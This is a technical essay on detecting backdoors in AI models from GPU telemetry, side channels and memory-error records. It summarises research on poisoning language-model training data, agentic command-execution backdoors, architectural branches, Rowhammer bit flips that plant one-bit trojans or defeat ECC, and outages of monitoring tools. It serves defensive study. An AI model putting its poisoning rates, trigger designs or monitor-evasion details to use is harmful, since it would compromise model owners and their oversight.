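*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) distinguishes backdoors in the training data, the stored weights and the model's architecture. Two more kinds depend on the hardware. An attacker can flip bits in memory while the model is in use, or prepare a model that gives different answers on different types of GPU, as *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) does.

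| What the attacker changes | Example | Possible physical trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages that link a trigger to harmful behaviour | Slightly different data values; in some models, different sizes of calculations |
| Stored weights | Extra training of a finished model | Power and activity of the extra training, if it runs on monitored GPUs |
| Program or architecture | A hidden branch that looks for the trigger | Extra operations on every input |
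| Bits in memory | Flipped bits in the weights of a running model | Unusual memory activity or memory errors during the attack |
| Behaviour on a particular GPU | Weights that turn a rounding difference into a different answer | Almost none, because each GPU works normally |

Telemetry is most promising for detecting backdoors that change the program or architecture. The hidden branch has to examine every input, so it adds some work even when the trigger is absent. It can also survive retraining. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of an image model and retrained it on clean data. The attack still worked 96.2% of the time, while a backdoor in the weights alone worked less than 2% of the time.

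A compromised compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, can add such a branch without changing the source code. A code review would miss it, but the GPU would still spend time on it. The extra work may be tiny, and because it is the same in every run, an operator would need readings from a clean version for comparison.

### The argument for poisoned data

Poisoned training data is much harder to detect this way. The argument that telemetry can't reveal it has four premises:

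1. Telemetry depends mainly on which operations the GPUs perform, how large they are and when they run.
2. Poisoned text can leave all of these unchanged.
3. The only remaining trace is the effect of data values on power, which is small for ordinary text.
4. Normal variation between batches hides this effect.

The second premise is sound for a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Training programs usually join documents into sequences of a fixed length, so the GPUs multiply matrices of the same sizes whether or not a sequence contains a poisoned document. If the poisoned documents replace other text, the number of training steps also stays the same. Fine-tuning can be an exception because some programs process examples of different lengths without joining them, so unusually long poisoned examples would take more time.

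### 250 documents among billions of tokens

The poisoned share of the data can be very small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to test how many documents an attacker needs to poison. The models had 600 million to 13 billion weights, and the larger ones trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

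The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, they measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text.

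With 250 poisoned documents, the attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but it failed with 100. The number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

If the largest model trained on batches of two million tokens, training would take 130,000 steps. At most 250 of them, or 0.2%, would include a poisoned document, which would make up less than 0.1% of the batch.

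The experiment is weaker evidence about harmful backdoors. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. More complex behaviour may also need more poisoned documents.

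Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor, which makes a model that operates a computer run the attacker's command. They trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put them through clean assistant and tool-use training. They gave the largest model 32 attempts at each prompt:

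| Trigger | Poisoned share of tokens | Prompts with the attacker's command in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| File path containing "anthropic" | 0.1% | 92.7% |
| String of rare characters | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| String of rare characters | 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 1.4% |

The last row comes from a single training run. A reliable attack of this kind may therefore need far more than 250 documents. But success increased with model size, so these figures may understate the risk for much larger models.

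The form of the poison also matters for telemetry. The poisoned documents behind these results stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a software change. Random tokens might produce unusual data values inside the GPU, but such a note probably wouldn't.

### How data values affect power

The first premise is only approximately true, because data values can affect power considerably. Transistors use energy when they switch, so a GPU draws more power when more bits change from one calculation to the next. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) compared the power an NVIDIA A100 drew when multiplying matrices of the same size but with different values. The GPU drew about 398 W when the matrices contained random numbers and 239 W when each matrix contained a single repeated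 value. Multiplying the random matrices was also about 4% slower.

In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also changed the matrices' values but not their sizes. They found power differences of almost 40%, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). The running time did not change in their main experiments because they chose a matrix size that avoided consistent throttling.

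Timing can change too. *Supercharging Olmo-core* reports a test on an NVIDIA B300 in which a set of matrix multiplications took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed random weights and 18.9 milliseconds with zeros, 39% less, possibly because a GPU at its power limit can run at a higher clock speed when fewer bits switch. But the test did not record power or clock speed, and the figures come from one run with five timed repetitions.

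These comparisons are extreme, since a real model's weights are neither all zero nor all equal. Runs with two kinds of random weights, normal and uniform, took 31.1 and 31.7 milliseconds, which differ by only 2%. Clean and poisoned text pass through the same weights, so their run times should differ even less. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two.

A rough upper estimate supports the third premise. Suppose a poisoned document changed the power draw by the full 159 W that separated the two cases on the A100. If the document made up 0.084% of the batch, average power across the cluster would change by only about 0.13 W per GPU during that step. Bhalachandra and colleagues found differences of up to 2% between machines doing the same work, which is about 8 W for a GPU drawing 398 W.

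The change would be larger on the one GPU that processed the document, but it might last only a fraction of a second. The operator would also have to distinguish it from the effects of code, tables and foreign languages in clean documents. The poison also changes the weights, and therefore the data values in all later steps. Shuffling the training data changes them too, however, and the operator has no clean copy of the run to compare it with.

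Averaging over enough repetitions of the computation could overcome the noise. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) uses repetition to infer private content from an A100's power readings. In training, however, the GPUs may process each poisoned document only once.

### Models that route text, and extra training

The second premise is false for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. In these models, the text determines how many tokens each expert receives, which in turn determines the sizes of the matrix multiplications.

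*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recorded these counts inside DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 1,664 experts across 26 layers. The loads on 353 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, while 85 experts showed a significant difference between prompts about two types of cancer. In *CipherGenome* (2026), a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a genetic sequence came from, using only the counts from 1,024 tokens of the sequence. It was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance.

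*Supercharging Olmo-core* reports that median throughput fell from about 96% to 89% of its reference level when tokens were concentrated on fewer experts, even though the total work was the same. A poisoned document could therefore affect timing as well as power.

But those classification results come from short texts on one subject, while a training batch mixes many documents. DeepSeek-V2 Lite sends each token to 6 of the 64 experts in a layer, so the average expert would receive about 188,000 tokens from a batch of two million. If all 1,680 tokens of a poisoned document went to one expert, they would add less than 1% to that expert's load. The training program has the exact token counts for each expert, but standard GPU telemetry doesn't include them.

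Extra training is easier to detect. An attacker who fine-tunes a finished model to add a backdoor has to run another training job. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports that NVML readings taken once a second can distinguish training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. These readings could expose an unauthorized training job in a cluster that should only be answering users' requests. If the 1.8% error rate applied equally to training and other work, one check of 10,000 GPUs that were only answering requests would still raise about 180 false alarms.

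A correct alarm would show only that someone had trained a model, not that the model contained a backdoor. In a cluster that runs many training jobs, one more would not stand out. The attacker could also train the model elsewhere. If they control the software that collects the readings, they could falsify them, a weakness that *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) emphasizes.

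### A limit on every detector

The argument can be made precise without knowing how the detector works. Suppose a training run is equally likely to be clean or poisoned, and a detector has to decide which from the telemetry alone. Let *r* be its recall and *f* its false-positive rate. Since each case has a probability of one half,

accuracy = ½*r* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½(1 + *r* − *f*).

The detector raises an alarm for a certain set of possible records. Poisoned runs produce a record in that set with probability *r*, and clean runs do so with probability *f*. The total variation distance *d* is the largest difference in probability that any set of records can have between clean and poisoned runs. It is 0 if the two kinds of run produce identical distributions of records and 1 if their records never overlap. Because *r* − *f* can't exceed *d*,

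accuracy ≤ (1 + *d*) / 2.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) gives this standard result about classifiers in terms of the error rate. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) apply it to backdoors in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*.

If *d* is 0.01, no detector can be right more than 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector with 80% recall would have to flag at least 79% of the clean runs, and one with no false alarms could catch at most 1% of the poisoned runs.

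The value of *d* depends on how much of the run the record covers. Suppose average power in a clean step follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 W, and poison raises the average by 0.1 W. For a single step, *d* is then about 0.01. If the steps are independent, the best possible accuracy for longer records is as follows:

| Poisoned steps | What the operator has to compare | Best accuracy |
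|---|---|---|
| 1 | That step | 50.5% |
| 250 | Those 250 steps, if the operator knows which to check | About 58% |
| 250 | The whole run of 130,000 steps | About 50.3% |
| All 50,000 | The whole run | About 99.7% |

The last row corresponds roughly to the 0.1% of poisoned tokens in Hu and colleagues' experiment, again with batches of two million tokens. The same tiny effect becomes detectable when it occurs in every step, but only if the operator knows the average power of an equivalent clean run to well within 0.1 W. A different room temperature or mixture of training text could shift the average by more than that. The fourth premise therefore depends on how often the poison appears and how well the operator knows the clean baseline.

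Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless each training example can take only very few values. This holds even for a detector that has the complete training data and knows the distribution of clean data. If the attacker changes only the data, the result also applies to telemetry, because telemetry can't provide more information about the poison than the data itself. The result doesn't rule out detectors for particular attacks.

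The theory also doesn't specify how large *d* is for a real training run. To estimate it, researchers would have to train clean and poisoned models repeatedly on the same GPUs and compare the records.

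## Reading tampering from power, emissions and counters

There appears to be no published attempt to detect a model backdoor from driver logs or routine telemetry on a training cluster. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests on single chips, in which researchers ran clean and altered models or programs and compared the physical signals. Detection was much easier in these conditions than it would be in a cluster, and several tests used sensors that data centers normally don't have.

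### Comparing a model with its trusted version

Most of the tests share one method. The researchers record the chip while it runs a version they trust, measure how much these recordings vary, and flag later runs that differ by more than that. Paul and Zuzak (2025), in *Michscan*, applied it to an STM32F303RC, a microcontroller for very small devices such as wearables and remote sensors. They measured its power draw 96 million times a second through a resistor in the supply line. The method has five steps:

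1. Before the device goes into use, it processes the same input 500 times with the clean model, and the researchers record the power each time.
2. They filter out everything except a narrow band around 225 kHz, where the computation shows up most clearly on this chip, and pick one recording as the template.
3. They calculate how closely each of the other 499 recordings correlates with the template.
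4. Later, the device processes the same input five more times, and they correlate these recordings with the template too.
5. They raise an alarm if the five new values would be very unlikely for an unchanged model, with a probability below 1 in 100,000.

The last step uses the Mann-Whitney test, which considers only how the values rank. Suppose all five new correlations are lower than all 499 trusted ones. If nothing had changed, the five new values would be equally likely to occupy any five of the 504 ranks. The number of ways to choose five ranks out of 504 is

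(504 × 503 × 502 × 501 × 500) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 266 billion,

so the probability of this result is about 1 in 266 billion.

Paul and Zuzak tested four small models for recognizing images or speech. They altered each model in three ways: retraining it with a backdoor, training its last layer on wrong labels, and changing four weights in that layer. With five recordings per check, they detected all 1,200 altered versions and raised no false alarms in 400 checks of clean models. In a separate test, they detected a single changed bit.

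With three recordings per check, the method caught only 9% to 27% of the models with four changed weights and wrongly flagged 26% to 77% of the clean ones. At the chosen threshold, a clean model should fail only about once in 100,000 checks, however many recordings each check uses. The stated probabilities are therefore probably less reliable than the results with five recordings suggest. Even those results are consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 0.9%.

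The method detects any change since the trusted recordings, so a model update, a failing component or a change in the environment can also trigger an alarm. The user needs new recordings for every device and after every update. More importantly, a backdoor already present during the trusted recordings becomes part of the reference. Paul and Zuzak assume the model is clean on delivery.

Their method is for users who can't read the model's weights. Someone who can read them can more simply compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit changes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes doing this on the GPU, because hashing a 100 GB model on the main processor can take several minutes. Measurement noise doesn't affect the hash, but the hash can't show whether the original model was clean either.

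### Altered weights on GPUs

Yilmaz and Keromytis tried a similar comparison on two low-end NVIDIA GPUs, the Quadro P400 and the GT 710, in *Resilience Analysis of Electromagnetic Side-channels against Weight Perturbations* (2024). They held a probe close to the back of each card and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while an image model decided whether pictures showed military aircraft. They used recordings of the unaltered model as the reference.

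Yilmaz and Keromytis altered the models by setting randomly chosen weights in one layer to zero or changing them by random amounts, so the models did not contain a real backdoor. They published the results as curves of detections against false alarms, averaged over both GPUs, and gave no single accuracy figure. They could not reliably detect the change when they set only a small share of a convolutional layer's weights to zero. Changes to the fully connected layers, which have more weights, were easier to detect.

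The size of the changes makes these results hard to apply to backdoors. Normally distributed random changes affected the signal broadly, but in the worst case they also reduced the model's accuracy from 86.5% to 50%, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question. Setting 20% of each layer to zero affected the signal more locally and reduced accuracy by only about two percentage points. This is probably the more relevant case, because an attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to have normal accuracy when the trigger is absent.

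*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer approach, in which counters inside the chip summarize each layer's output, for example by the share of values close to zero. A small classifier compares these summaries with a stored profile of the clean model. Existing GPUs don't have such counters, so the researchers imitated them in software on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They estimate that the real circuits would add less than 4% to the chip's area and about 10% to the time per answer.

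The attack in these tests flips bits in the stored weights. Detection depended strongly on which bits changed:

| Flipped bits | Detection accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% |

For language models, detection accuracy ranged from 74% to 95%. It was lowest for BERT-Large, where flipping 200 bits reduced the share of correct answers from 91% to 1.25%. A few test questions would have revealed that damage more reliably than the counters did. The attacks mostly aimed to ruin the model's accuracy, so an operator can't infer from these results whether a well-hidden backdoor would change the counters.

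### Inputs that contain the trigger

A backdoor may be easier to detect while it is active. In *UniGuard* (2024), Yan, Qiu and Zhang tested this on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. One part of the chip ran NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source AI accelerator, and another part contained a voltage sensor. When the chip draws more power, its voltage drops and signals travel through its circuits more slowly, so the sensor can track power use by measuring how far a signal gets in a fixed time.

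The reference also differed from Michscan's. Yan and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled recordings of both normal and attacked runs, and it could then classify a single run. The attacks included images with a backdoor trigger, adversarial images (altered slightly to mislead the model) and queries meant to copy the model. The two figures in each row come from models for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10):

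| Result | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered images detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Adversarial images and copying queries detected | 92.1% | 90.9% |
| Normal images classified correctly | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| False-positive rate for the backdoor class | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 93.3% |

The overall accuracy figures combine adversarial images and copying queries into one class because some copying attacks use adversarial images. With separate classes, the figures are 87.9% and 89.4%. If one image in 10,000 contained a trigger and the rest were normal, only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct at the MNIST rates.

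Recall for a new type of trigger, a small square of pixels, was 83.1%. Moving the sensor to another part of the same chip without retraining the detector had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to between 41% and 48%. Adding recordings from the new positions to the training data raised accuracy to between 70% and 91%. A detector trained on one GPU might therefore work poorly on another, even of the same model.

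It is also unclear whether the detector learned to spot the model's response to the trigger or just the marked images, since a trigger changes both. To separate the two, the researchers would have to give the same marked images to a clean model, and they report no such comparison.

A GPU's activity can reveal similar information when it runs a language model. *RouteScan* (2026) reports that when OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, ran on an RTX 5880, the number of threads the GPU launched for each expert closely followed the number of tokens routed to it. A classifier using these measurements distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones of the same structure with an F1 score of 0.892. But the two groups largely overlapped in a plot made without the labels. The test involved no backdoor, and it required NVIDIA's profiler Nsight, which records far more detail than routine monitoring does.

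### Altered programs and performance counters

An attacker who alters the program that runs the model can change which operations the GPU performs. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes using the GPU's performance counters, which record events such as executed instructions and memory accesses.

They inserted a rarely used memory operation before and after each kernel, the basic unit of a GPU program, to mark where it starts and ends. For each program they recorded 100 trusted runs as a reference, then another 100 normal runs and 100 attacked ones. A stretch of the recording counted as normal if its correlation with the reference was above 0.8, and four mismatches in a row triggered an alarm. The table gives averages across the tested programs:

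| Attack | GPU | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a program through a memory error | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping layers of an image model | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Repeated memory access that can flip bits | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Memory access that slows other programs | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

Short kernels caused the most false alarms. One sorting program triggered an alarm in 25% of normal runs because some of its kernels yielded fewer than 20 counter readings. Even a 2% false alarm rate would produce 200 false alarms each time an operator checked 10,000 healthy GPUs.

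Skipping a layer lowers the instruction count, but a backdoor in the weights does not change it, because the GPU executes the same instructions with different numbers. Almusaddar and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor, and their method seems better suited to detecting the hidden branches described earlier.

### Why the method is harder to use in a cluster

The first obstacle is that a training GPU does several things at once, such as calculating one result while it sends another. In the ShadowScope tests, recordings of the image model AlexNet running alone had an average similarity of 0.98 to the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity fell to 0.90 when a small unrelated program ran alongside AlexNet. Almusaddar and colleagues warn that this may increase false alarms. Overlapping kernels also make it hard to tell which one caused a change in the counters.

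Routine telemetry is also much too coarse for this kind of comparison. DCGM Exporter takes a reading every 30 seconds by default, while Paul and Zuzak's equipment would take 2.9 billion readings in that time. Performance counters can supply more detail, but reading them slows the program. Operators also often disable access to the counters because these can reveal information about other users' work.

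The reference itself causes further problems, which Kimpson (2026) studied in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. A coil around the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200, a current data-center GPU, measured the current about 200,000 times a second. The reference covered a small language model's normal work of generating text, reading prompts and idling. The detector classified five-second stretches of the recording and flagged all ordinary training, 0.6% of normal text generation and 0.1% of idle time.

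These low rates depended on a reference recorded over several days. In a separate check with a reference from about four minutes of a single run, the detector flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of text generation on other days. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference, the detector flagged every stretch of it. A training cluster constantly runs new code, new model sizes and new mixtures of data, so much of its normal work would be missing from any reference.

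An incomplete reference can also make a detector miss activity it should flag. In one variant, Kimpson trained the detector only on recordings of text generation but also used idle recordings to set the alarm threshold. The idle recordings scored as so unusual that the threshold rose above almost everything, and the detector flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training. It raised no false alarms, so nothing in normal operation would have revealed the fault. Kimpson recommends regularly running work that should trigger an alarm. For backdoors, that would mean training models with known backdoors on the same hardware.

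Even with the complete reference, the detector would raise too many false alarms in a large cluster. Kimpson tried to reduce them by requiring three of five successive stretches to look abnormal before the detector raised an alarm, but it still raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of normal work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

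The most basic obstacle is that a new model has no clean version to record first. If a company used the first weeks of training as the reference, any poisoned data in those weeks would count as normal. In Kimpson's experiments, when full fine-tuning made up only 7% of the recordings from which the detector learned normal work, it no longer flagged a separate full fine-tuning run. Poisoned data may also leave no measurable trace.

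### What telemetry can classify

GPU telemetry is much better at showing what kind of work a GPU is doing. The repeated steps of training can give the power draw a recognizable rhythm. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* tests this on a single GPU, using a detector that learned only from power readings taken while Llama models trained. The detector recognized Qwen training as similar, and it clearly distinguished text generation and the training of ResNet-50, an image model. Training BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary. The abstract gives no accuracy figure.

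*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* reported the 98.2% accuracy mentioned earlier from tests on nine GPU models, with a false-positive rate of 3.1%. According to Kimpson, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reached 97% accuracy from supply-current measurements, including on model families the classifier had not seen.

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only recognize training, not a backdoor. A classifier that learns from Llama and also recognizes Qwen has to rely on features their training shares, regardless of the data or the finished model. It should therefore label both clean and poisoned runs as training, and the better it generalizes, the less the difference between them should affect its output.

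In one of Kimpson's tests, some runs performed all the calculations of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed. The detector flagged these runs just as it flagged ordinary training. If it can't distinguish a model that is learning from one that isn't, it is very unlikely to show what the model has learned.

### Security of the monitoring tools

All of these methods also assume that the readings arrive and are genuine. In 2026, the security company Lava found a flaw in DCGM Exporter that could interrupt the readings (Help Net Security, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*, 2026). The program's debugging pages can keep a request open for as long as the sender chooses. An attacker without a password can crash the program by sending enough of these requests at once to exhaust its memory. The operator can then no longer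 monitor the GPUs' health and activity, and the extra load may slow jobs on the same server.

Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers whose DCGM Exporter was open to anyone. The servers exposed metrics for more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organizations, and about a quarter of them also exposed the debugging pages. Lava reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified software package, so it can occur without a configuration error by the operator. NVIDIA published a security bulletin on July 28, and Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that a fix is available.

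The flaw lets an attacker stop the readings, but not change them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry from Croatia's computer security authority, rates the flaw's effect on availability as high, on confidentiality as low and on data integrity as none. A sudden gap in the telemetry can therefore come from an attack as well as from a dead GPU or a monitoring fault. The driver log helps distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on DCGM Exporter.

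All the exposed servers also sent their readings unencrypted, so someone who controlled part of the network route could in principle alter the readings on the way to the operator. The open pages showed each GPU's model and identifier, how busy it was and whether it had errors, which could help an attacker choose a target or a time when the GPU was not busy.

AMD says that a flaw in its equivalent tool could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration without logging in. According to AMD, the flaw affects only tools installed as a Debian package, and firewalls greatly reduce the risk in most data centers. After such a change, accurate readings could still mislead an operator into looking for a hardware fault in a GPU that someone had deliberately reconfigured.

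Detecting tampering is harder when the person who controls the GPUs is the suspect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a well-equipped owner can modify or virtualize the GPUs. The study estimates how heavily a GPU is in use by timing computations and memory accesses, without relying on the GPU's built-in counters.

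## Backdoors that depend on hardware: memory bit flips and GPU differences

An attacker who changes a model by flipping bits in memory may leave more evidence than one who poisons the training data, because ECC can detect and count the flips. A backdoor that exploits normal rounding differences between GPU types leaves no such evidence.

### Rowhammer on GPUs

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits it has no permission to change. Researchers call this effect Rowhammer.

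*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 for workstations. The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and a flip took at least 12,300 accesses to a nearby row within that time. Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks for 30 hours each with ECC switched off and found eight bits that flipped. They found none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080.

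They then used four of these flips against five image models with 16-bit weights, on a GPU that attacker and victim used in turns. As in the fault-injection experiments, the effect depended on the position of the bit:

| Flipped bit | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest exponent bit | 71.3% | 0.1% |
| Fraction bit | 71.3% | 71.2% |

The models choose among 1,000 categories, so 0.1% accuracy is no better than guessing. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each hitting a different weight, but about eight attempts were enough to ruin a model. This was sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the model failed on all inputs and a short test would have exposed the damage.

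ECC corrects single bit flips, so NVIDIA recommended enabling it. But on the A6000, ECC slowed AI programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes a later attack, reports that two cloud providers left ECC off by default on such cards.

### An attack that defeats ECC

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger attack from the same University of Toronto group. With ECC off, the attack flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the first attack, and about 378,000 on an RTX A5000. At such rates, several flips sometimes fall within the same 16-byte block, the unit that ECC protects on these cards, and ECC can correct only one flip per block.

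The researchers could enable ECC only on the A6000. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that silently corrupted the data. The detected errors came about once an hour, and each left the GPU unusable until a reset. Because only one of the 95 errors was silent, the true share of silent errors could be anywhere from almost zero to about 6%.

Lin and colleagues also used both kinds of error to gain administrator rights on the host computer. After a detected error, programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to exploit the corrupted data if the host did not restrict the GPU's access to main memory. Administrator access is probably a greater danger to a model's owner than the flips themselves, because an attacker who has it can rewrite the weights and delete entries from the local log. Only copies of the log on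 another machine would remain reliable.

OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity among researchers, summarizes the guidance NVIDIA updated in August 2026. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but together with limits on the GPU's access to main memory. It also advises operators to monitor corrected and uncorrected errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, and to review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

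GPUThor worked on four card models, all of which use GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware reported that another team found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs it tested vulnerable. Large training clusters mostly use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Lin and colleagues caused no flips on the ones they tested. The H100's memory chips have their own error correction, but several flips in the same block can defeat this correction too, so The Hacker News (2025) overstated the protection when it reported that the H100 is not affected. Researchers have also flipped bits in HBM2 chips on a test bench, with about 20,000 accesses.

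### A backdoor from one flipped bit

*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single bit flip can plant a backdoor. The attack changed one weight in an image model's last layer, which converts image features into a score for each category. In one example, the flip raised the weight from 0.107 to 1.707, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 86.43% to 86.40%.

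The trigger is a faint pattern that strongly activates the feature connected to this weight. If the feature has a value of 10, it adds about 17 to the score of the attacker's category, instead of 1 with the original weight. The model then chooses that category for almost any image that contains the pattern. Neither the flip nor the pattern has much effect alone:

| Images | Model | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Success with flip and trigger | Trigger only | Flip only |
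|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 99.96% | 14.3% | 10.2% |
| Traffic signs, 43 categories | VGG-16 | 0.16 | 99.35% | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 99.93% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ViT-B-16 | 0.003 | 99.33% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues flipped real bits in the main memory of two ordinary computers, not in a GPU. Their published code reproduces the success rates by changing the weight in software, without Rowhammer. The Toronto group flipped bits in GPU memory but did not use them to plant a backdoor. Combining these separate results into a complete attack on GPU memory is plausible, but neither group has demonstrated it. The attacker would also need a copy of the model's weights and a program running on the same machine.

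The models were image classifiers with 32-bit weights, and the results may not carry over to language models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes another one-bit method, which targets models that store each weight in fewer bits.

### Why a random flip is different

A random memory error is very unlikely to have the same result. In the CIFAR-10 model, 789 weights in the last layer had a bit pattern that suited the attack, with one suitable bit in each. The model has about 11 million weights, or 360 million bits, so a random flip has about a 1 in 450,000 chance of hitting one of those 789 bits. It has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit of a weight, and most other flips would do little or nothing.

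Even a flip in a suitable place would not give the model a chosen behaviour. Without the trigger, the CIFAR-10 model picked the target category for 10.2% of images, about the share expected with ten categories. Someone who discovered the flip could then calculate a matching trigger, since Li and colleagues also choose the bit before the trigger. But a working backdoor with a specific trigger is strong evidence that someone designed it.

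A flip in memory does not change the model file on disk, so reloading the model removes the backdoor. A hash of the weights in memory would reveal the flip only if it is computed while the flip is present. If the flip happens near the end of training, the program may save the altered weight as part of the finished model.

### What the records would contain

What an operator can see depends on how many bits flip within one protected block. With ECC on, the results on the A6000 were as follows:

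| Flipped bits | What ECC does | What the records contain |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error | A higher count of corrected errors |
| Two | Detects the error but can't correct it | An uncorrectable error in the driver log, normally Xid 48, then a reset and row remapping |
| Three | Mistakes them for a single flip and changes a fourth bit | A higher count of corrected errors, although the data is wrong |

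The last row comes from the single silent case and means that an error counted as "corrected" may not have been. *GPUHammer*, AMD's response to the first attack, describes ECC as either fixing or reporting such corruption. That is true of one or two flips, but the NVIDIA result shows that it is not always true of three.

Records of a backdoor attempt are most complete when the attempt fails. Li and colleagues' method needs one bit flip, and if ECC corrects it, the error count rises and the model stays clean. With ECC off, the flip installs the backdoor, and there is no error count or message to record it.

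An attacker usually has to search for vulnerable cells first, which is easier to notice. On the A6000 without ECC, Lin and colleagues found about 600 new flips an hour. With ECC on, most of these would appear as corrected errors. Lin and colleagues also describe a slower search that avoids uncorrectable errors and takes about four days, but it would presumably still raise the number of corrected errors.

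The count is limited as a warning because it becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stops rising, which could happen within hours at that rate. It also doesn't include the errors' locations, whereas the driver logs the location of an uncorrectable error. On newer GPUs, the memory chips may correct some flips themselves, so fewer errors would be visible.

### Telling an attack from bad memory

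Most memory errors have ordinary causes. At the error rate of Delta's H100s, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have nearly three uncorrectable memory errors a day without any attack, so a single Xid 48 is no reason to suspect one.

A high error rate on one GPU is not enough to identify an attack either. The attacked A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour and ran out of spare rows in one bank within 18 hours. But failing memory can also produce many errors quickly, as it did on one GPU in Lablup's cluster.

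Comparing errors over time and across tenants (the users who share the hardware) is more informative. A bad memory chip stays in its GPU, so its errors should continue when another tenant takes over. Errors from an attack should stop when the attacker's program stops, and may start again on the next GPU the attacker uses.

Suppose four GPUs have uncorrectable errors in one week, each while the same tenant is using it. If that tenant uses 5% of the cluster's GPU time and the errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. With 20 tenants of that size, the probability that it happens to any of them is about 1 in 8,000. Coincidence would be a poor explanation, but the tenant might simply be running a program that puts unusual stress on weak memory.

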